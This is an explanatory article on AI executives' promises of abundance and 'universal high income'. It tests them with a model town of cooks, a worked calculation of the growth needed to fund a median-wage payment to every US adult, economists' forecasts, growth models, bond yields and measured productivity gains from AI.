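# AI abundance: how to judge the promise, and how it is used to sell AI

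## What "AI abundance" means and who promises it

AI abundance is the claim that artificial intelligence will make most goods and services plentiful and cheap. Several leaders of AI companies go further and predict broad abundance, in which nearly everyone shares in the plenty, including people whose jobs disappear. This prediction often comes with a proposal to pay people. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone that covers basic needs. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, prefers the phrase "universal high income" (UHI), by which he means a payment to everyone large enough for a comfortable life, though he gives no amount.

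Executives tend to promise abundance when people worry that AI systems will do most of what employers now pay people to do, and that most households may then no longer live on wages. They reply that there will be so much to go round that people will live well anyway. They may be right, but that depends on a few economic quantities, which can be defined with a model of a very small economy.

### A town that makes only meals

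A hypothetical town makes only meals. It has 100 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 200,000 hours. They cook a million meals a year and sell them for $10 each. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. The kitchens buy nothing from outside the town, so its GDP is $10 million. Its productivity, meaning output per hour worked, is five meals, or $50.

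The cooks earn $30 an hour, which comes to $60,000 each and $6 million in all. That is 60 percent of the town's income. Economists call this the labor share, the part of national income that people receive for their work. The other $4 million is capital income, which goes to the owners of the kitchens as profit, interest and rent.

The town's kitchens can use AI in two ways. Augmentation means AI helps a worker do a task. Software plans the menus and the ordering, all 100 cooks keep their jobs, and each makes 50 percent more meals, for a total of 1.5 million. Automation means AI does the task in place of the worker. Robots take over the stoves, 50 cooks lose their jobs, and the remaining 50 run kitchens that also produce 1.5 million meals. Suppose the augmented cooks keep their 60 percent share, and the cooks who keep their jobs after automation still earn $30 an hour.

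| | Before AI | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with jobs | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Hours worked | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Meals | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| GDP at $10 a meal | $10 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Meals per hour | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Total wages | $6 million | $9 million | $3 million |
| Labor share | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Capital income | $4 million | $6 million | $12 million |

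GDP rises by half under both automation and augmentation. Productivity rises more under automation, where it triples, but half the town then has no wage. So you can't tell from either number how people are doing. Augmentation doesn't guarantee the outcome in the middle column either. If owners kept the whole gain, wages would stay at $6 million and the labor share would drop to 40 percent without any layoffs. Economists call the part of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay the pass-through, and here it would be zero.

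The automated town could still look after everyone. Paying each of the 50 jobless cooks their old $60,000 would take $3 million, a quarter of the owners' income. But the owners would have to choose to pay, or the town would have to make them.

Suppose competition among the robot kitchens halves the price of a meal to $5. GDP in dollars falls to $7.5 million, below where it started, even though the town makes 50 percent more meals. Economists therefore track real GDP, which values output at fixed prices and here rises by 50 percent. A cook who still earns $60,000 can now buy 12,000 meals instead of 6,000, but a cook with no income still can't buy any.

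Output per hour rises when a firm merely buys more machines, so economists also compute total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Studies of AI often refer to this measure.

### The promises, with their dates

Musk made his promise outside the West Wing on September 29, 2026, beside President Donald Trump, who had just hosted the leaders of the big AI companies for lunch. Musk told reporters that "by FAR the most likely outcome" was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income instead of just a basic one. He said robots and superintelligence would bring everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present could get, himself included. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, quotes him most fully. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*,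 report that earlier that month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the leading firms to slow down, and that Musk too had wanted safety measures to have time to catch up.

A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that jobs had always changed, and gave the example of the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand, a job that nobody wants back (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

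Elon Musk used the phrases "age of abundance" and "universal high income" in a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). In November 2025, he told a Saudi-US investment forum that robots would "make everyone wealthy", that work would become optional and that money would become "irrelevant" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, he wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The post had more than 32 million views within hours, according to The Washington Times (2026).

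In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk said that money would not matter by 2036. The reasoning, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, is that people want money for the goods and services it buys, so it will lose its purpose once machines produce more of both than anyone can consume.

At an infrastructure conference on March 11, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, repeated a remark he had seen online that people have spent centuries organizing society around scarcity and must now quickly learn to organize it around abundance. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, quotes him on why this will be hard. Altman says capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, which shifts if people can no longer "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI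 models. He wants intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", but he expects a "painful adjustment" over the next few years and said of the remedy, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." He also guessed that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". That would not necessarily make people poorer, because dollar GDP can fall while real GDP rises, as in the example of the half-price meals.

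Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI speaks of "universal basic provision". Both phrases come secondhand from a newspaper column by Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at the UCL Policy Lab in London, who wrote it after the November 2025 forum and does not date either phrase. By her account, Hassabis expects people to share the gains "fairly", while Suleyman has in mind access to powerful AI systems and digital services, almost as an entitlement, rather than cash. That is narrower than an income, since nobody can pay rent with it. Early in 2026 Hassabis also told *Fortune* of a "kind of new renaissance", with a shakeout over the ten years before it.

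Amodei describes losses as well as gains. In an interview with Axios in May 2025, he described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job. The other four, in the remarks above, put no number on the jobs lost. At the White House, Amodei again spoke of both gains and "very real risks", while Musk spoke of abundance.

### Smaller and more conditional forecasts

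Some people in the industry promise much less. Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from AI whoever is right. On stage with Musk in November 2025, he went no further than saying, "Everybody's jobs will be different."

In a 2024 estimate cited by Kanchwala, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to lift the economy by only about 1 percent by 2035. In the town of cooks, that would be 10,000 extra meals on top of a million, compared with the 500,000 in the table. AI systems could do far less in 2024 than they can now, so the estimate is more useful as a low figure than as a forecast for today's technology. Still, a forecaster who starts from it has to explain a very large gap between it and Musk's forecast for 2036.

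Hertz accepts that AI will raise output but doubts that the gains will be shared. She argues that the payments are due to start only after AI has delivered its productivity gains, and that by then a few people will already own the chips, models and platforms that produce them. Owners rarely volunteer to dilute their stakes, she writes, and expecting it of AI's owners is like expecting Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state. Welfare states did come, though, through votes and taxes and against considerable resistance from owners. The comparison therefore supports the claim that owners' generosity will not be enough to spread the gains, and that politics may take a long time to do it.

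She has two further objections. The first is that most countries have no leading AI firm to tax, so it is unclear who would fund their citizens' incomes. Musk, for example, promises better medical care to everyone in the world, but the checks he describes come from the US government. The second is that a payment, however large, does not replace the purpose and standing that people get from work. This objection would hold even if abundance arrived on time and everyone had a share of it, so it can't be answered in economic terms.

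Vinod Khosla, a veteran Silicon Valley investor, accepts Musk's forecast on one condition. He wrote in July 2026 that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg's July article takes him to be separating two problems, building the technology and finding the political will to spread its benefits. Medical care, the example Musk chose at the White House, illustrates the difference. Stanciuc reports that healthcare spending in 2024 came to $14,775 per American, nearly double the average in similarly rich countries, and that Americans die about 3.7 years younger. Some 26.7 million of them had no health insurance throughout last year. High spending partly reflects high prices, which a robot surgeon might bring down, so the figures do not refute Musk. But they do show that a very rich country pays more than any other for a service and leaves millions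 of people without cover.

### Five claims inside one promise

A promise of abundance combines several claims, which is why Khosla and Hertz can agree with Musk about machines and disagree with him about incomes. One claim can be true while another is false, and each needs different evidence.

1. Output will rise greatly.
2. Prices will fall.
3. Nearly everyone will share in the gains.
4. Some mechanism will carry the gains to people: wages, lower prices, government payments, or shares in a fund that the public owns.
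5. All this will happen by a stated date.

In the automated town, output is up by half but half the workers have lost their income, so the claim about output holds and the claim about sharing fails. If the price of a meal stays at $10, the claim about prices fails too. A date also matters, because without one nobody can tell whether a promise has failed or is just late.

Musk makes the plainest claim about output, which is that machines will make more than people can consume. Hilotin lists what that would require: much more capable AI, humanoid robots reliable and cheap enough for mass use, far more automated manufacturing, plentiful energy and computing capacity, and AI medicine that is demonstrably better in many fields. Musk treats these as likely, and his company Tesla is building a humanoid robot, Optimus.

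Musk told *The Economist* that deflation, a general fall in prices, would be the main economic problem of the era. He has also claimed that his checks would cause no inflation. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2026) calls that claim possible but naive.

He says abundance will be shared but doesn't define sharing. "Everyone" sometimes means everyone in the world and sometimes means Americans who have lost their jobs to AI. The phrase "universal high income" is similarly ambiguous. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* mainly explains it as costs falling so far that everyone can afford to live well, but then describes a guaranteed federal paycheck. These are different promises, because a cook with no income needs the paycheck, while one who kept a job might do very well on cheap goods alone.

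Musk has only outlined how universal high income would be paid. He told *The Economist* that the Treasury should "issue people checks", but Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, an article on an investor-news site, notes that he gave no dollar amount, eligibility rules, source of funds or timetable. An earlier proposal was more specific, though it never became law. In February 2025 Trump said he was considering paying out a fifth of the savings from DOGE, the federal cost-cutting drive of which Musk was the public face. The version in circulation would have paid each tax-paying household up to $5,000 if the savings reached $2 trillion. Musk is forecasting a payment that the Treasury would make, and neither Tesla nor SpaceX has any part in the arrangement as he describes it.

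Money is supposed to stop mattering in 2036. Musk has not said when the checks would start, and that date matters more to someone who loses a job in 2028. At the White House he talked about the most likely outcome, but press accounts of his remarks include no year.

Splitting a promise this way can mislead. The last few paragraphs combine an X post, an interview and a press appearance into a promise more complete than anything Musk has said on one occasion. Combining them also hides a conflict, because in April he offered the checks as a cure for unemployment and in September he played unemployment down. A claim he leaves unstated may still be true, and he may not have been asked about it.

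The list of five claims is useful for finding what is missing from a promise, but poor for computing the odds that the promise comes true. If each claim had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent, and a critic could make any promise look weak by dividing it into enough claims. But the claims are connected. Governments find it easier to pay people when output is soaring, which raises the chance that all five hold, in principle to as much as 80 percent. Other connections could lower it, since the kind of automation that raises output fastest may also reduce wages most.

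### A promise with an amount in it

Musk names no sum, so checking his promise requires choosing one. In the test promise used here, every US adult receives each year what a median full-time worker earns today, whether or not they work. This is an example for calculation, not anyone's proposal, but it seems a reasonable reading of "high".

Half of workers earn more than the median worker and half earn less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), the median for full-time workers was $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, or about $64,000 over 52 weeks. The Bureau's average for 2025, $1,204 a week, gives about $63,000 a year. The newer figure is better for a promise about today's pay.

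The number covers 122.2 million wage and salary workers who usually work 35 hours a week or more at their main job. It leaves out the self-employed, and it is pay before tax. It also leaves out what employers contribute to health insurance, which a person who loses a job may well lose too, so the reporter who interrupted Musk raised a concern that even a $64,000 check would not fully address.

The test promise would affect people very differently. The median full-time worker in a service occupation earns $811 a week, or $42,172 a year. Someone who lost that job and received the check would be almost $22,000 a year better off. In management and professional occupations the median is $1,671 a week, or $86,892 a year, and someone who lost that job would be nearly $23,000 a year worse off. A couple would receive $128,128 between them. A promise that everyone will be well off has to mean something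 for both the workers who would gain and those who would lose.

"Today" also needs a definition, because a check fixed at $64,064 would lose value as prices rise. Median full-time pay rose 1.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while consumer prices rose 3.5 percent, so that pay bought about 2 percent less than it had a year earlier. The test promise therefore means the purchasing power of $64,064 at the prices of the third quarter of 2026. If Musk is right about deflation and prices halve, a check for $32,032 will keep the promise, but the economy will still have to produce the same quantity of goods for people to buy.

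## Work out how much growth the promise needs

The test promise gives every US adult $64,064 a year at today's prices. The economy would struggle to pay that now, but the people who promise abundance expect growth to make it affordable. How long that would take depends on the total cost, the share of GDP that can go to the payments, and the growth rate.

### The bill

The United States had 73.1 million people under 18 in 2024, or 21.5 percent of the population, according to the Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025). That implies a total population of 340 million, including 267 million adults. The Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) reports that the population grew by 1.8 million in the year to July 2025. If the number of children held steady, there are now about 269 million adults. Fortune's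 *U.S. debt now equals the whole economy* (2026) puts GDP at about $32 trillion.

1. 269 million adults × $64,064 = $17.2 trillion a year.
2. $17.2 trillion ÷ $32 trillion = 54 percent of GDP.

The GDP figure is rounded. The last official dollar level in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026), a Federal Reserve data series, is $31.1 trillion for the third quarter of 2025. In *The U.S. economy is running hot and stuck on a hamster wheel*, Ma (2026) reports that GDP in current dollars has been growing by more than 6 percent a year. That growth would bring GDP to about $33 trillion, and the bill would then be 52 percent of it. With either GDP figure, the bill takes more than half of what the country produces, and the rest has to cover everything else, including the new machines the promise depends on.

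Suppose instead that the payments can take at most a fifth of GDP, the share needed to pay the jobless cooks in the automated town. The fifth is an assumption, since nobody has established where the limit lies.

3. $17.2 trillion ÷ 0.20 = $86 trillion, the GDP at which the bill is a fifth.
4. $86 trillion ÷ $32 trillion = 2.7.

So the economy must grow to about 2.7 times its present size. An economy that grows at a steady rate g multiplies by 1 + g every year, so this takes ln(2.7) ÷ ln(1 + g) years. The table gives the number of years for several growth rates, and for a more generous and a less generous limit.

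| Growth per year | Payments may take 30% of GDP | 20% of GDP | 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 24 years | 40 years | 68 years |
| 3.5% | 17 years | 29 years | 49 years |
| 5.3% | 11 years | 19 years | 33 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 10 years | 18 years |
| 15% | 4 years | 7 years | 12 years |

Musk says money will not matter by 2036. For the test promise to cost only a fifth of GDP by then, the economy would have to grow by 10.4 percent a year, starting now. The 10 percent annual growth that Amodei considers possible would come close to meeting that date.

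### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The number of adults will change. If it grows by 0.5 percent a year, as the whole population did in the year to July 2025, the cost grows too, and keeping the promise takes 50 years instead of 40 at 2.5 percent economic growth. At 15 percent, it takes only about three months longer.

Growth makes the test promise affordable only because the check's buying power stays at today's level while the economy becomes 2.7 times as large. By the time the payments are affordable, someone who lives on them will be much further behind the average than a median worker is now. A check that kept pace with GDP per adult would avoid this, but it would always cost 54 percent of GDP, however fast the economy grew.

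The $17.2 trillion is also a gross figure. If a manager keeps her job, receives the check and pays the same amount in extra tax, her check costs the Treasury nothing, so the net amount redistributed could be much smaller, depending on the taxes.

It is also easy to choose the wrong growth rate. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that pace the test promise needs about 24 years. But an annual rate projects three months of growth over a whole year, and the previous three quarters were much weaker. The rate was 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 2.5 percent in the first, according to the bureau's *GDP Price Index* (2026) page, and 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace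 in third quarter* (2026). Over all four quarters the economy grew about 2.3 percent, and at that pace the promise needs 44 years.

The Bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, so a single revision changed the figure by almost as much as the difference between the top two rows of the table. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) shows estimates of 2.9 percent for the current quarter. Brown attributes the upward revision partly to the AI buildout and software investment. That spending counts toward GDP immediately, but households don't consume data centers, and any increase in the supply of other goods comes later.

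### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organizations), 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute led the survey with colleagues. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

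They gave their best guesses about the economy, then answered again for three scenarios of what AI can do in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI assists people and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents judged for themselves how quickly people would use the AI.

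On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The median forecasts for annual real GDP growth were as follows.

| Group | 2025–2029, best guess | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, best guess | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
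| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5 percent is above the typical forecast of government agencies and private forecasters, which is 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Even at 2.5 percent, the test promise would take 40 years to meet. If AI progress is rapid and machines outdo people at most tasks, growth of 3.3 to 3.5 percent would make the economy about 2.2 times its present size by 2050. The payments would then take 24 percent of GDP, which still falls short of the target.

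The forecasts vary widely around the medians. For the late 2040s with rapid AI progress, the typical economist saw an 80 percent chance that growth would fall between 1 and 7 percent. The test promise would take 15 years at 7 percent growth and a century at 1 percent. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent.

In the same scenario, more people would need the money. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect the share of adults who have or seek a job to fall from 62.6 percent in early 2025 to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. The economists also expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of all wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023.

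Karger and colleagues found that the long-run forecasts differ mostly because economists disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, more than about the pace of AI. An economist who expects slow growth might doubt that very capable AI will arrive, or might expect it to arrive and change little, and the second kind of disagreement explained more of the variation. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over whether such AI is coming.

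The respondents answered before the AI results of autumn 2026, and many would probably give the rapid scenario more than a 14 percent chance today. But if an economist became certain of that scenario and kept the same view of its effects, their growth forecast would rise only from 2.5 to about 3.5 percent, and the wait would shorten from 40 years to 29. Even rapid AI progress would bring 15 percent growth only if the economists are wrong about how economies respond to it.

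They could be. The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and only 147, about 3 percent, finished the survey. People willing to spend eight hours on such questions may not resemble the rest. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists whose experience level or region was underrepresented, and the results changed little. But weighting can't correct for the fact that no respondent has experienced 15 percent growth in a rich country. Even in the boom from 1951 to 1973, the US economy grew by an average of 4.06 percent a year.

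### Why growth could be much faster

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic models in which growth falls outside that range. It examines what would have to be true for that to happen, but doesn't assign probabilities.

At present, machines need workers. If the town of cooks buys a second stove for every cook, it gets few extra meals, because the cooks are already busy. Labor limits output, so lasting growth has come from making each worker more productive. That growth has been roughly 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

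Now suppose that machines can do everything a worker does, including building more machines. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K the number of machines, L the number of workers and B what a worker produces. A is the number of new machines that one machine could build in a year. More machines no longer run short of workers, so output can grow simply because the machines multiply.

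For example, a firm owns 100 robots, and each produces goods worth half its own cost every year, so A is 0.5. The firm spends 40 percent of that output on new robots, which buys 20, and 5 old ones wear out, so it starts the next year with 115. The growth rate is sA − d, where s is the share of output the firm reinvests and d is the share of robots that wear out each year. Here it is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 15 percent, without any improvement in the technology. If engineers then double A to 1, growth rises to 35 percent, and if they keep improving the robots, the growth rate keeps rising.

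The result depends heavily on A. If a robot takes five years instead of two to produce output worth its cost, A is 0.2, and the same saving gives growth of only 3 percent. So an economy with robots that can do every job might grow no faster than the US does now, if the robots are expensive enough.

AI that does research could raise A, though in these models the effects of automating research alone are less certain. It speeds up growth if many machine researchers can usefully work in parallel, but growth may stay limited if something else holds research back. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production is enough to transform growth, and that automating research as well would hasten the change.

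Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. They also cite a 2024 model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year, but wages collapse unless the government redistributes income. At 18 percent growth, the test promise would take about six years to meet, and the promised money would be the only income many people had.

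Trammell and Korinek add that rising wages would eventually make such machines worth building, as long as someone can build them, however high the price. That is a reason to expect rapid growth at some point, but not necessarily by the date given in the promise of abundance.

### What could hold it back

Robots also need land, energy and minerals, and building more robots doesn't create more land. Trammell and Korinek account for this with a model in which land receives a fixed share of income. In the long run, the economy's growth rate then equals the growth rate of technology divided by that share. With a land share of 5 percent, about the upper end of what natural resources earn today, technology growth of 1 percent a year supports economic growth of 20 percent a year. In today's economy, where labor also limits output and capital earns only about a third of income, the same technology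 growth supports economic growth of about 1.5 percent.

By the same formula, if the things that robots can't make received 20 percent of income, growth would settle at 5 percent, and the test promise would need about 20 years. Trammell and Korinek think that a hard limit is far off, partly because people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. They also acknowledge that if the economy can't find substitutes for some fixed resource, that resource's share of income will rise toward 100 percent and growth will stall. The 5 percent income share was measured in an economy without self-building machines, so it may be a poor guide to one that has them.

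The economists in the survey pointed to more immediate limits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The economists also cited shortages of energy and chips, the years it takes to build power plants, data centers and robot factories, an aging population, falling immigration and trade wars.

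Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which came out after the results that the survey respondents had not seen. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organizations change, and that better models alone do not speed up that change.

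A delay like this can put a dated promise years behind schedule, even if fast growth follows. Suppose the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year for ten years while firms learn to use AI, and then by 15 percent a year. The test promise takes 15 years instead of 7. If adoption takes twenty years, the promise takes 24. Someone who loses a job during the delay gets no benefit from the boom until it begins.

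The next lag may be shorter than past ones. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to get the most from electric motors, whereas software reaches its users over the internet. This argument is stronger for office work than for cooking or construction, where someone still has to make and deliver the robots.

### The interest-rate test

Investors have a reason to think carefully about growth, and anyone can check the prices at which they trade, as a commentary in The Japan Times argues. A boom across the whole economy should show up in long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. The commentary also notes that Nvidia's market value had passed $4 trillion, but a high share price means that investors expect large profits at one company, and a few companies can do extremely well in an economy that grows by 2 percent.

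One reason is that lenders can invest elsewhere. In the example above, a robot earns half its cost each year, or 45 percent after wear. Nobody who could buy one would lend to the government at 5 percent, so the government would have to offer more. Trammell and Korinek give the general rule that the interest rate has to match the return on capital.

The other reason is that people who expect to be much richer soon have little cause to save. They would rather spend now, and borrowers have to pay them more to wait. Economists summarize this as

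r = δ + ηg

where r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, g is the growth of spending per person, and η measures how much they dislike having little now and a lot later. With an impatience of 1 percent and η equal to 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent gives 16 percent.

Ma reports that ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.16 percent in September 2026, before inflation. Brown puts inflation at 3.8 percent over the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. The real rate is about 1.4 percent if lenders expect inflation to stay there, and about 3.2 percent if they expect it to fall to 2 percent. Both rates fit an ordinary economy and are far below 16 percent. Buyers of these bonds also accepted about 5 percent a year to be repaid in dollars in 2036, the year by which Musk expects money not to matter.

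Musk's forecast of falling prices complicates this. If investors expected prices to fall by 5 percent a year, the same 5.16 percent yield would be worth more than 10 percent in real terms. With inflation at 3.8 percent, it seems unlikely that many of them expect this. Still, the real rate depends on the price changes investors expect, which we can't tell from the yield alone.

High rates wouldn't prove much either, because they have other causes. Ma's article is about the federal debt, and heavy government borrowing can raise yields whatever investors think of AI. The article also quotes an expectation that GDP in current dollars will grow by closer to 4 percent a year in the medium term, which is too slow for a boom unless prices fall steeply.

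The argument about saving also assumes that lenders expect to share in the growth. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI and get none of the gains has reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Low rates could therefore mean that people expect no boom, or expect one that won't benefit them.

The test is weaker still if investors expect the growth to come late or doubt that it will come. A ten-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over those ten years. If they were sure that real rates would stay at 2 percent for eight years and then jump to 16 percent for the last two, the ten-year real rate would be about 4.8 percent. If they gave that jump only a one-in-ten chance, the rate would be about 2.3 percent. That is only 0.3 points higher than with no chance of a jump, too little to distinguish from ordinary market movements. Current yields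 are therefore good evidence that investors are not counting on explosive growth in the next few years, but almost no evidence against a modest chance of it in the mid-2030s.

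## Check the productivity gains measured so far

For the economy to reach 2.7 times its present size, people and machines have to produce far more per hour. Economists have measured AI's effect on output in single tasks, whole jobs, firms and national economies. The gains usually shrink at each step from task to national economy, so AI can greatly speed up a task and still leave GDP almost unchanged.

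### Single tasks

The first trials found large gains. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarizes two well-known ones. In a writing experiment with 453 professionals, those who had ChatGPT finished in 40 percent less time and wrote better texts. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. Both studies used models much weaker than today's.

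In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools tasks from their trade, some deliberately beyond their training. A random part of the group had access to AI. On the tasks beyond their training, AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. Counting only the minutes saved would miss part of this gain, because some apprentices probably could not have done the work at all without AI.

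Measuring only speed can also miss a drop in quality. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 128 office workers at a multinational industrial company. Those with AI were faster at all three tasks. The quality of their work rose when they had to package existing knowledge or create something new, but fell when they had to find things out.

Trials are getting harder to run as the tools improve. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025. It started a second trial that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. According to METR (2026), ten programmers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Neither result rules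 out a small slowdown. But METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because some programmers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. So the people and tasks that gain most from AI are the most likely to be missing from the data.

Even a perfect trial of AI on a task covers only a small part of someone's week. Researchers choose the task, and the rest of the job may not get any faster.

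### Whole jobs

Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, asked 20,275 US workers in the summer of 2026 how much time AI saves them. A third use it at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more, while 55 percent do not use it regularly. The 9 percent who say they save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. In information technology, 74 percent of workers report saving at least an hour a week, compared with 20 percent in hospitality and service jobs, so a gain measured among programmers can't be applied to waiters.

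These are workers' own estimates, and the online sample was not random. METR warns that programmers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable.

Scientists report some of the largest time savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, more than a sixth of a 40-hour week, and putting most of that time back into research. Google has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI to scientists. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI.

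About 44 percent of the same scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41 percent reported a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses. If a lab can test ten ideas a month and AI doubles its ideas from 20 to 40, the lab still tests ten, so it gains only if AI also helps it pick better ones.

Checking takes up some of the saved time as well. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five. The time needed varies by field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system.

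A worker's saved hour adds to the firm's output only if the worker does something useful with it and colleagues can handle the result.

### Firms

AI agents have spread furthest in the software industry, which also keeps unusually good records. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They assume that the groups would have changed in the same way without the tools.

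AI agents, which can carry out long tasks largely by themselves, raised the number of lines of code written by 30 percent and the number of code changes submitted for review by 23 percent. The amount of finished work, such as bugs fixed and features completed, hardly changed. Chen and Stratton could not distinguish the effect from zero and could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Code review had become the bottleneck. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent a larger share of the code back for changes. The finished tasks don't seem to have become bigger either, which would have been a gain that counting tasks misses. The result might change if firms find a reliable way for AI to review code too.

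Most firms report smaller gains than this. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69 percent used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain was 0.29 percent. Executives expected a further gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the US expected about 2.25 percent. On average they expected output to grow by only 0.8 percent, because they also planned to employ fewer people.

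These averages are rough because executives chose from five categories, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a "small" gain as 2.5 percent and a "large" one as 7.5 percent. The share of firms using AI also depends heavily on the question asked. This survey found that 78 percent of US firms use AI, while a Census Bureau survey put the share at 18 percent in December 2025. The executives' yearly forecasts of their own sales and hiring have been accurate, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously, though they have no such record on AI.

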